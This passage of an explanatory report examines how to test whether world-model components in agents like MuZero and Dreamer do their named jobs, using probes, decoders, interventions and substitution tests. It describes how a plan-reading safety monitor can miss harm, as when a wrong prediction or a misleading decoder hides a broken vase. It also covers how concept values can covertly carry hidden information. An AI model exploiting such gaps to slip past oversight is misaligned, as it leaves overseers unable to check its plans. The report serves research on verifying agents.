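Training on varied situations also helps, because it makes shortcuts fail. The countdown in the five-square game survived only because all its training games went right. A Sokoban agent faces new arrangements of walls and boxes, so it can't rely on memorized routes. But variety can't expose mistakes like the one about the blue room.

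The evidence on whether limited capacity makes a network's parts more legible is mixed. A network too small to memorise separate answers is more likely to learn one general rule, and the modules that recognised digits specialised more when they were small. But a small network also has less capacity for anything that does not affect the reward, which is why Branwen expected small copies of large models to lose more of their knowledge. In Letcher and colleagues' experiments with the robot arm, larger networks generally earned more reward and contained more accurate models. A network's size relative to the number of situations may matter more than its size alone. Othello has far too many possible games for any network to memorise, so even a large network benefits from tracking the board.

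Pretraining on prediction can lead a network to represent things that a later reward may not require. The Othello networks show that prediction alone can produce an accurate and usable model of a board. They don't show whether that model would remain after later training on reward, which is what Branwen and Turner disagreed about. A direct test would be to continue training the network trained on 20 million games, now only to win, and use probes and interventions at regular intervals to check whether it still represents the whole board and uses that representation.

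## How to test whether a component does what its name says

If an agent's world model really predicts the world, people can read the agent's plans and stop a dangerous one in time. Ivan Vendrov proposed this in *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* (2022), a post about an architecture by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory tracks current and predicted states. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module gives those states a single "discomfort" score. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and outputs its first action. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the others to the task.

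Vendrov argued that this design would make an agent much easier to interpret, because the agent plans explicitly with a model that only predicts. If people could understand the model's latent states, they could check each plan for catastrophic states before the agent acted. But he warned that the world model or the configurator might learn implicit policies, especially under end-to-end training. For example, a world model might learn to predict harmless outcomes for certain actions regardless of their real effects, and so determine what the agent does.

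A commenter pointed out that LeCun's paper never says the system trains end to end, and thought separate, swappable modules would suit the system better. Vendrov corrected his post but still expected some joint training, since the configurator must learn to adjust the other modules. He also noted that gradients of the cost can reach the world model. According to Meta AI, LeCun wants to use these gradients for "planning, reasoning, or learning". Learning with them would change the world model's parameters to suit the cost, whereas planning changes only the proposed actions.

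Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was "moderately optimistic" that the world model could remain just a world model, because designers can tailor its structure and learning algorithm narrowly to that job. Of those who were less hopeful, one feared that the model's states would be a "shifting inscrutable mess", and another thought that dividing a system into parts helps if each part trains separately, since people can then reason about each part from its own training procedure. MuZero suggests that Byrnes's optimism depends on separate training. Its dynamics network has the structure of a model, but without a training target of its own, it became an unreliable model.

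### A vase in the red room

The game with the red and blue rooms shows how plan reading can fail. In that game, a door leads to the red room, but the dynamics network returns the code for the blue room. Suppose a vase stands in the red room and the blue room is empty. The only move in either room is to run across it, which earns 1 point. Running across the red room also breaks the vase, but this does not change the reward.

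Before the agent acts, a safety check decodes every state in the plan and looks for damage.

| Move | What the plan shows | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the door | An empty blue room | The agent faces a red room with a vase |
| Run across | No damage, 1 point | The vase breaks, 1 point |

The plan passes the check, but the agent breaks the vase. The model predicted the room wrongly, and the decoder drew exactly what the model predicted. The agent had no hidden aim. Training would never have corrected the predicted room, because the model's rewards, values and policies were all correct.

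A model that left out both the colour and the vase would be just as useless for this check, even though it could pass the two-route test for a world model. LeCun's design allows such omissions. Meta AI describes the world model as a simulator of the part of the world relevant to the task, and gives the example of a driver who doesn't need to predict the position of every leaf by the road. But people may care about things the task doesn't depend on, so a test of the world model has to cover whatever the safety check is meant to detect, as well as what the agent needs.

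### Comparing outputs with the truth

The most direct test is to run the component and compare its output with the correct answer. The doubler from the two-number network fails this test because its trained weight multiplies by 3.35 instead of 2.

Latent states are harder to compare because they have no agreed units. MuZero's encoder and dynamics network can use different codes for the same situation, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong. Researchers first have to translate both codes into something with a fixed meaning, such as a reward, a picture or the presence of a vase. Comparing rewards, however, would miss the mistake about the room.

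The tests also have to include actions that the agent would not take. In the five-square game, the countdown is correct for all four moves to the right and wrong for all four moves to the left. If the test games came from a player who went left 1% of the time, the countdown would appear 99% accurate. Testing both actions equally often would give 50%, and measuring accuracy separately for each action would show that all the errors are on moves to the left.

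For dangerous actions, the correct answer may be hard to get. A car company cannot cause crashes to find out whether its model predicts them, so it has to rely on accident records or on a simulator that may have errors. And even a component whose outputs are all correct may not influence what the agent does.

### Probes with control tasks

A probe can translate a latent state into a chosen quantity, but it may have learned to compute that quantity itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a second, meaningless task. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word the same random tag everywhere it appeared, so a probe could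 learn the tags only by memorising them word by word.

They defined a probe's selectivity as:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags equally well, but the large one could also memorise almost any set of tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably prevent this. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

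Other papers have questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is a rather trivial exercise in memory, because it gives a word like "love" a single tag, although in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore doubts that random tags measure only the probe, since a latent state may contain information that makes them easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring roughly how many bits are needed to specify the correct labels with the probe's help. It reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe.

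A control task should preserve any shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether copying a latent state from a chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. Mehrafarin and colleagues (2026) had found that states from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

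Using a probe to test a component's function requires a second control, which is to train the same probe on the component's input. High selectivity alone does not establish a function, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it as a sign that the latent state encodes the property. The doubler outputs 3.35x, so a linear probe can recover 2x perfectly by multiplying by about 0.6. The same probe could not fit random numbers, so its selectivity would be high. But another linear probe could recover 5x or 100x from the same output, and all of these values could also be recovered from the input.

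### Information that the network does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes find only information that matters to a network's task. Their networks read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They trained a comparison set on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of networks for the tense of new sentences.

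| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property never varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The figures are for one of the four architectures, and the others gave similar results. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the networks used tense to reach their judgements.

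Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied. A network can therefore pick up some irrelevant information during training and keep much more from its initial word vectors.

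In a further test, Ravichander and colleagues had networks judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the answer, but probes still detected it far more often than chance. They detected it less well in smaller networks, which fits the argument that limited capacity makes a network drop information the task doesn't need.

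If a latent state records the vase accurately, the safety check can use that information when reading a plan, even if the planner does not. But nothing in training keeps unused information accurate, so a probe that worked last month may fail after more training.

### Decoders trained during or after training

A decoder can reveal errors that nobody thought to probe for, because it draws the whole scene. Researchers can train it together with the network or train it afterwards on a frozen network. Training them together adds a term to the loss:

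L + λ · ‖D(sᵏ) − oₜ₊ₖ‖²

Here D is the decoder, o is the real observation and λ sets the weight of the new term. The gradient of this term passes through the latent state sᵏ into the dynamics network and the encoder, so it changes the networks the decoder is meant to test. In the vase game, the term would penalise the blue room, and the dynamics network would probably learn to return the red one. The decoder's pictures would then be a fair guide to that network, but not to one trained without the decoder.

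If researchers freeze the network before training a decoder, the gradient changes only the decoder. This could help settle whether the heavier decoder loss in Guei and colleagues' Breakout experiments changed the latent states. If a strong decoder trained on a frozen, plain MuZero reconstructed the screens equally well, the information must already have been in the latent states.

A decoder trained on a frozen network can still mislead, depending on its training examples. If it trains only on encoded states, each paired with its own picture, it learns that the blue room's code means an empty blue room, so decoding the plan exposes the mistake. But if it trains on predicted states paired with pictures of what really happened next, the blue room's code is always paired with a picture of the red room and the vase. The decoder will then draw the vase correctly, hiding the fact that the dynamics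 network returned the wrong code.

This is harmless until the same code also has to represent something else. If a second door leads to the blue room, the code will be paired with each picture half the time. A decoder trained to minimise squared error would output their average, a purple room with a half-transparent vase.

A decoder trained only on encoded states has the opposite weakness. If the dynamics network has its own code for each situation, this decoder may draw nonsense from predicted states that contain the right information. Both decoders are therefore worth training and testing in situations that neither has seen. The decoder trained on predicted states should still draw correct pictures there if the dynamics network's code is consistent, but not if the decoder only memorised a correction for one door.

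Either decoder may leave out a small object because a few pixels hardly affect its loss, as happened with the ball in Breakout. For a safety check about vases, a probe trained only to detect vases works better than a decoded picture.

### Interventions that create their own effect

In the vase game, researchers could overwrite the blue room's code in the plan with the red room's. The predicted reward and the chosen moves would stay the same, so the planner evidently doesn't depend on which room it is. This is also a reason to be cautious about reading plans, because training on reward is least likely to keep a feature accurate when it has no effect on the planner.

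When an intervention does have an effect, the explanation may be less simple than it looks. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied interventions that change a latent state along one direction, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers. They gave the example of a network that copies its input x by way of three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

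The third number carries x to the output. The first also equals x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and copy in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes as if this direction carried the input, even though h₃, which normally carries it, is still 1. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because of h₁, which the output ignores, and copying that difference switches on h₂, which is normally inactive.

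Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to supply "Mary" at the end of sentences in which Mary and John went to a shop and John gave something to someone. The researchers searched for a direction that recorded which name had come first, then copied in the value along it from a sentence with the names in the other order. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

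| What the researchers copied | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the hidden numbers in one layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the running total of all layers' outputs | 140.7% | 74.8% |

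Copying the whole layer had none of the intended effect, even though copying a single direction had a large effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". The direction in the running total passed their further checks, so they don't reject the method as a whole.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that such effects reflect how networks spread information over many numbers. They also applied the check from the third row of the table to the copying network, using h₃, the direction everyone agrees is correct. After they removed the part that the output ignores, the intervention produced 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct direction.

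This calculation depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as in an ordinary intervention along a direction, makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without rescaling. The check therefore fails to separate the two directions in this tiny network, with or without rescaling.

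Wu and colleagues also objected that the direction in the layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regarded as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same decision, so a part that shifts the preference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues criticised a second experiment too, on factual knowledge, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction fitted to one pair may only force one answer, so researchers should fit it on many examples and test it on others.

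The two groups disagree about what to call the effect, but a test can avoid the problem either way. Researchers can copy the whole component's activity in addition to copying one direction, and check whether the altered state resembles any that occurs in normal use. The state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in normal use, where h₂ is always 0 and h₁ always equals h₃.

### When other parts compensate

Another common intervention is to remove a component and see how much worse the system does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that this can make an important component look unimportant. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with that layer's output on unrelated prompts.

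In some cases, after a layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more to the correct answer than it normally did. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that normally adds 10 points to the answer's score would therefore lower the score by only about 3 points.

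Here the later layers responded to a different input without any change in their parameters, whereas the thermometer learned to compensate for a faulty part. McGrath and colleagues don't know what causes the effect. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, which forces a network to cope with missing units during training, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without it.

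To avoid this mistake, researchers can measure a component's direct contribution to the output, then remove the component and record how every later component changes. Removal can also exaggerate a component's importance. Setting a latent state to zero may disrupt the rest of the system only because no such state occurred in training, as may have happened with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. McGrath and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing a layer's output with its real outputs from other prompts instead of zeros.

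### The substitution test

In a substitution test, researchers replace the component with one that correctly performs the named job, then measure the whole system's performance. Replacing the trained doubler with a true one leaves the second weight at about 1.79, so the system's output drops from 6x to about 3.6x. The rest of the system had adapted to something other than doubling, even though the probe recovered 2x perfectly. If the researchers keep the true doubler and retrain the second weight, it settles at 3 and the output returns to 6x. The named division of labour was therefore possible, but the original training had not produced it.

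Researchers have to fix the units before the test, because any label can pass if they choose the units after seeing the result. For example, they could defend the label "doubles its input" by saying that the trained component doubles its input in units of 1.67. A substitute that used those units would leave the output at 6x, but so would one that multiplied by 5 in units of 0.67.

MuZero already contains a suitable translation. After a move, the researchers can take the real next observation, encode it and use the result in place of the predicted latent state:

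g*(h(s), a) = h(T(s, a))

The prediction network should be able to use these states, because its training included encoded observations. The real game supplies the reward.

If performance drops when a correct component replaces the learned one, this suggests that the rest of the system relies on the learned component's errors. QMDP-net comes close to an example, since the same planning algorithm reached the goal far more often with the learned model than with the correct one. A rise in performance suggests that the system used the learned component for its named job but the component did it badly. He et al. saw performance rise when they gave MuZero's search the real environment.

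The hardest result to interpret is no change in the agent's behavior, because the original component may already have been correct or may have made no difference. In the five-square game, for example, the agent still goes right every time if researchers replace the countdown with a correct model and the prediction network values every square correctly. They can distinguish the two explanations by also substituting a deliberately wrong component. A model that always returned the same state would also leave the agent's moves unchanged, because the policy network breaks the tie, so the planner's choices cannot have depended on the countdown.

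The result also depends on what the researchers measure. In the vase game, a correct dynamics network would earn the same reward as the faulty one, so a test based on the score would miss the fault. But with the correct network, the safety check would detect the vase in the plan and stop the agent. People who want to rely on plan reading should include the check in the system they test, and count how many dangerous plans it catches with the learned model and with the correct one.

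### Software for testing world models

Researchers have mostly had to rewrite these tests for each kind of world model, because the standard software assumes a language model that has no actions or imagined futures. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduced WorldModelLens, a free program that gives different world models a common interface. Every model must provide four functions, which encode an observation, advance the latent state, supply a starting state and draw a sample when the state involves chance. A model can also declare optional parts, such as a decoder or a reward predictor, and the program skips any analysis that needs a missing part.

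WorldModelLens can train probes, record latent states over time and let a model imagine a future from any state. It can also replay a recorded episode with one latent state changed, which shows how the change affects the future that the model predicts. For models that predict a probability distribution over latent states, it measures surprise at each step:

surprise = D_KL( q(z | o, s) ‖ p(z | s) )

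Here p is the model's predicted distribution for the latent state z, q is its distribution given the real observation o, and D_KL measures the difference between them. This adapts the two-route test to environments that involve chance. It would detect a model that predicts the wrong room behind the door, if the two rooms have different codes.

To summarise an intervention, the program compares a run on normal input with a run on corrupted input, then copies one state from the first into the second:

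recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the model scores 10 on the normal input, 2 on the corrupted one and 8 after the copying, the recovery is 0.75. The program limits the result to between 0 and 1, which hides any intervention that lowers the score below 2. For example, copying the whole layer in GPT-2 had a slightly negative effect, which would appear here as 0.

Challagundla and colleagues wrote adapters for several model families, including Dreamer, but demonstrated their analyses only on I-JEPA. I-JEPA predicts hidden parts of an image in a latent space, following the approach LeCun proposed for his world model. They ranked the parts of the image by how much attention the model gave them, and again by how much they affected its prediction, as estimated from gradients. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and in three of the four layers the agreement was indistinguishable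 from zero. Attention alone would therefore be a poor guide to which parts of an image this model uses.

Leaving the program attached but inactive slowed I-JEPA by about 12%, while recording everything made it almost seven times slower. Challagundla and colleagues call the software an alpha version, and these timings are not final. I-JEPA also has no actions or rewards, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the program would work for checking an agent's plans.

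## Training methods that tie a component to its function

Developers who want a component to do the job it is named for can add a gradient that pushes it towards that job, block one that pulls it away, or do both.

### Reconstruction and consistency losses

MuZero's loss has a term for the reward that the dynamics network predicts, but none for the latent state it predicts. Other researchers have added two terms for that latent state:

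L_d = Σₖ ‖D(sᵏ) − oₜ₊ₖ‖²

L_c = Σₖ ‖sᵏ − h(oₜ₊ₖ)‖²

L = L_MuZero + λ_d · L_d + λ_c · L_c

The reconstruction loss L_d compares the observation decoded from the predicted latent state with the real observation. The consistency loss L_c compares the predicted latent state with the encoder's output for that real observation. Both give the dynamics network a gradient that doesn't depend on rewards, values or policies.

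In the game with the red and blue rooms, suppose the encoder's code is 1 for the red room and 0 for the blue one. The dynamics network wrongly returns 0 after the door opens, so the consistency loss is (0 − 1)² = 1. Its gradient raises the predicted code but also lowers the encoder's code for the red room. If both change at the same rate, they meet at 0.5. The two routes now agree, partly because the encoder gives the two rooms more similar codes. In the extreme case, the encoder could give every observation the same code, and the loss would be zero.

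To prevent this, de Vries and colleagues blocked the gradient into the encoder's codes for later observations. Training then changes only the prediction, which in the example reaches 1, the correct code.

A consistency loss only makes the dynamics network agree with the encoder, and the encoder can still leave out things such as the vase. A reconstruction loss penalises leaving out the vase, but only by as much as the vase's pixels add to the reconstruction error.

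De Vries and colleagues tried each loss separately on two small control tasks. In MountainCar, both losses brought the encoded and unrolled paths closer together, and the consistency loss made them nearly coincide. Agents trained with either loss also learned faster than plain MuZero, but all the agents ended up performing equally well. In a single run, an agent with the consistency loss and a latent state of four numbers kept solving the task with up to 200 steps between real observations, while the others got worse beyond 10.

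Neither loss helped in Cart Pole, where plain MuZero solved the task about 75% of the time. The researchers suggest that extra targets help most when rewards are rare. In Cart Pole the agent gets a reward at every step, so the reward alone soon gives the latent space a useful structure.

EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from little data, also has a consistency loss. The loss uses SimSiam, which passes the two latent states through small extra networks before comparing them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) credits EfficientZero with the best results at the time on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play per game. But it attributes EfficientZero's lead to several other techniques, such as prioritised replay, and notes that EfficientZero restarted levels early. The score therefore doesn't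 isolate the effect of the consistency loss.

### Play with and without a decoder

Guei and colleagues compared their decoder-trained networks with networks trained the same way but without the reconstruction loss. For the board games, they set the rating of the network without a decoder to 1,000 Elo and had the two networks play 200 games. For Atari, they averaged the scores of the last 100 games played in training.

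| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9×9 Go (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A lead of 89 Elo points corresponds to winning about five games in eight. However, the researchers also trained Go networks with eight combinations of the two loss weights, and the networks' ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. Eight Breakout networks scored between 331 and 384. The differences in the table for these two games could therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder has no significant effect on overall performance, which agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' findings.

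The consistency loss made the decoded Breakout screens much clearer but made almost no difference in Go. All the Atari networks in the table were trained with it, including those without a decoder, so the comparison doesn't show how the two losses together affect play relative to plain MuZero. A heavily weighted reconstruction loss can also make training unstable. Guei and colleagues saw occasional spikes in this loss that seriously damaged both play and decoding, and they limited the size of the decoder's gradients to prevent these spikes.

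### How Dreamer separates its model from its policy

In MuZero, the policy loss also trains the dynamics network, whereas DreamerV3 trains its policy separately from its world model. Hafner and colleagues described DreamerV3 in 2023, and their paper on it, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

DreamerV3's world model has its own loss:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

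L_dyn = max(1, D_KL( sg(q) ‖ p ))

L_rep = max(1, D_KL( q ‖ sg(p) ))

L_pred trains the model to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the game continues. The other two terms, L_dyn and L_rep, are consistency losses that compare two distributions over the latent state. The encoder computes q from the real observation, and the model predicts p without seeing that observation. The stop-gradient operator sg passes a value forward but sends no gradient back, so L_dyn changes only the prediction and L_rep changes only the encoding.

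The weights pull the prediction towards the encoding ten times as strongly as they pull the encoding towards the prediction. With a squared error in the two-room example, the codes would meet at about 0.91, compared with 0.5 without a block and 1 with a full block. The encoding's small movement makes it easier to predict. Both terms have no effect once the difference falls below 1, to keep the latent states from becoming predictable by losing information.

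The policy network, which Hafner and colleagues call the actor, learns from imagined sequences of about 16 steps inside the model. Its loss changes only its own parameters, so the model gets no gradient towards a distortion that would let the actor earn more imagined reward. Freeman and colleagues' module lacked this protection because they trained it to increase the reward.

Gradients from predicting rewards and values also shape the model's latent states, so the model is not completely isolated from the task. But those gradients reduce prediction errors, whereas the actor's gradient would raise the predicted return whether or not the prediction was true.

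Hafner and colleagues blocked each of these signals in turn on 14 tasks. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on the reward and value gradients. An earlier version, DreamerV2, depended just as heavily on the image gradients. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), blocking those gradients improved scores on 3 tasks, lowered them on 51 and made no difference on one.

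These results are evidence against the idea that predicting pixels mostly wastes capacity. DreamerV3 also outperformed MuZero on 57 Atari games with much less computation, but the two programs differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle the question.

Capacity is a more serious problem when the image contains a lot of distracting movement. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) describes a version of Dreamer that reconstructs only the parts of the image relevant to the task. Another model marks those parts, and an extra decoder predicts the marks so that the system can detect parts that were wrongly left out. Letting the extra decoder's gradient into the world model reduced performance significantly, so the researchers blocked the gradient. This also makes the decoder a more neutral test of what the world model's states contain, since it can't reshape the states it reads.

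The choice of what to reconstruct determines what the model has to represent. A mask that keeps only what matters for the reward would remove the vase from the reconstruction target. *MuDreamer* (2024) does without reconstruction altogether. According to the paper, the reconstruction loss in the original Dreamer makes all the information about the observation pass through the latent state.

### Where IRIS and DIAMOND represent the ball

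IRIS and DIAMOND also learn to predict future observations. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how IRIS alternates between training this model on real games and training a policy on games the model generates. DIAMOND generates the next frame by starting from noise and removing it in steps.

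In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on both models' latent states for 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. Scores are R² values, which are 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.

| Breakout | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
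| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, where the screen is simpler, linear probes at the best layer reached 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

The near-perfect figures for the paddle and the score are weak evidence, because a linear probe could read both from the raw pixels. The ball figures are better evidence, since the models made its position far easier to read. But they don't show that IRIS's dynamics component, the Transformer, works, because the image encoder already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout and the Transformer raised this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the encoder locates objects while the Transformer handles change over time, but accepts that probes on single frames can't fully test this.

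Zhang tested whether IRIS uses the information by shifting the Transformer's states along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these directions, but it is weak evidence because larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the output more. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, which matters because random vectors diverted the agent in about 30% of cases in the Sokoban experiments. Zhang also measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved the right way.

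Replacing one token at a time gave a rough picture of which parts of the screen IRIS relies on. In Breakout, the most important token covered the score and some of the bricks. Zhang's three replacement methods produced nearly the same ranking, so this result doesn't depend on one particular method.

### Playing Pong inside a frozen model

If a world model predicts its environment well, a new policy should be able to learn the game by training inside the model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this with five agents, DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM, whose world models learn partly by predicting or reconstructing images.

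Lu and colleagues trained each agent once and froze its world model. Each agent roughly matched or exceeded its published score. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using that agent's learning method, and had the policy play 20 games of real Pong. The first side to score 21 points wins, so the final point difference ranges from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
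| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The gap seen in Pong appeared in most of the 26 games of Atari 100k. The new policies did worse than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The researchers left out DIAMOND because it would have needed too much computation.

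Lu and colleagues let a policy trained in real Pong play inside each model, and the generated frames showed errors. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model and changed direction for no reason in Simulus's. The player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's model, and STORM's model responded incorrectly to the player's actions. The frames looked consistent when the agents' own policies played, so these models, like MuZero's, were more reliable on familiar play.

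Zhang's probes had decoded the ball's position almost perfectly from DIAMOND's latent states in Pong. The two studies used separately trained copies of DIAMOND, but together they suggest that a model can represent the ball's current position well and still simulate the game poorly.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents succeed because the model keeps learning. The model only has to generate useful experience close to the current policy, and new games correct it as the policy changes. If the model is frozen, new games no longer correct its errors, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

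To test whether constant correction explains the gap, the researchers froze the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER got slightly worse, Simulus did not, and STORM's results followed no steady pattern. Constant correction therefore explains only part of the gap. The exact size of any one gap is uncertain because they trained each original agent only once.

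### Giving the ball more weight

Many of the visible errors involved the ball, which covers very few pixels. Lu and colleagues therefore added a loss for the ball alone:

L_ball = Σ m · (x − x̂)² / max(1, Σ m)

Here x is a pixel's real value and x̂ its predicted value. The mask m is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the number of pixels on the ball gives a small object the same weight as a large one. Suppose a model misses a four-pixel ball on a 96 × 96 screen, with an error of 1 at each of the ball's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The average error over the whole picture is only about 0.0004, but the ball loss is 1. Even with a weight of 0.1, the ball loss would contribute about 230 times as much as the whole-picture average.

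The researchers trained three copies of each model with the extra loss and three without, all on the same 100,000 steps of recorded play. They then trained identical new policies on the images each model generated.

| Model | Without ball loss | With ball loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

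The ball loss helped four of the five models, but none of the new policies came close to winning 21–0. The gains may be somewhat inflated because, for each model, Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the loss and kept the one that did best on this same test, while the version without the loss had only one attempt. Results also varied widely between copies, especially for TWISTER.

A local training target can improve what it measures without correcting a fault elsewhere. STORM's main fault was its response to actions, and a better picture of the ball doesn't fix that. In Simulus, the loss trained only the image encoder and decoder, not the dynamics. The policies did better, but the imagined games showed no clear improvement.

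With a better world model, an agent can learn more without playing new real games. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) presents Dreamer 4 as the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. According to the paper, earlier world models could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments. Dreamer 4's success suggests that models trained to predict can avoid the failures seen in Pong, although it doesn't show that every prediction is accurate.

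### Labelled concepts

Instead of predicting a whole picture, designers can label the particular facts that a component should report. A concept bottleneck model does this by passing everything through a few numbers with agreed meanings, such as "vase present", before it produces its answer. The gradient for one of these numbers, c, has two parts:

∂L/∂c = ∂L_task/∂c + λ · ∂L_label/∂c

The second part ties c to its label, but the first still rewards any use of c that improves the answer, so c can carry extra information. Suppose the label for "vase present" is 1, and the room's colour would also be useful to the rest of the system. The encoder could return 1 for a vase in a blue room and 0.9 for a vase in a red room. Both values round to the correct label, and the squared error for the red room is only 0.01, but a later component can recover the colour from the difference.

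This matters when a person wants to correct the system by editing its concept values. Changing 0.9 to 1 would give the later component the value that stands for a blue room, even though it looks like a harmless correction.

Designers can train the concepts first and then freeze them, so that the task's gradient cannot train c to encode something else. c may still leak some information, because a less confident value such as 0.7 might reveal that the room is dark. Rounding c to 0 or 1 before passing it on removes this information. The later component then gets no information about the colour, and performance may fall unless the designers add a label for it.

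The neural module networks had a similar leak through their word encodings. Pretraining two modules and blanking out the leaking words still left the networks well short of full faithfulness.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

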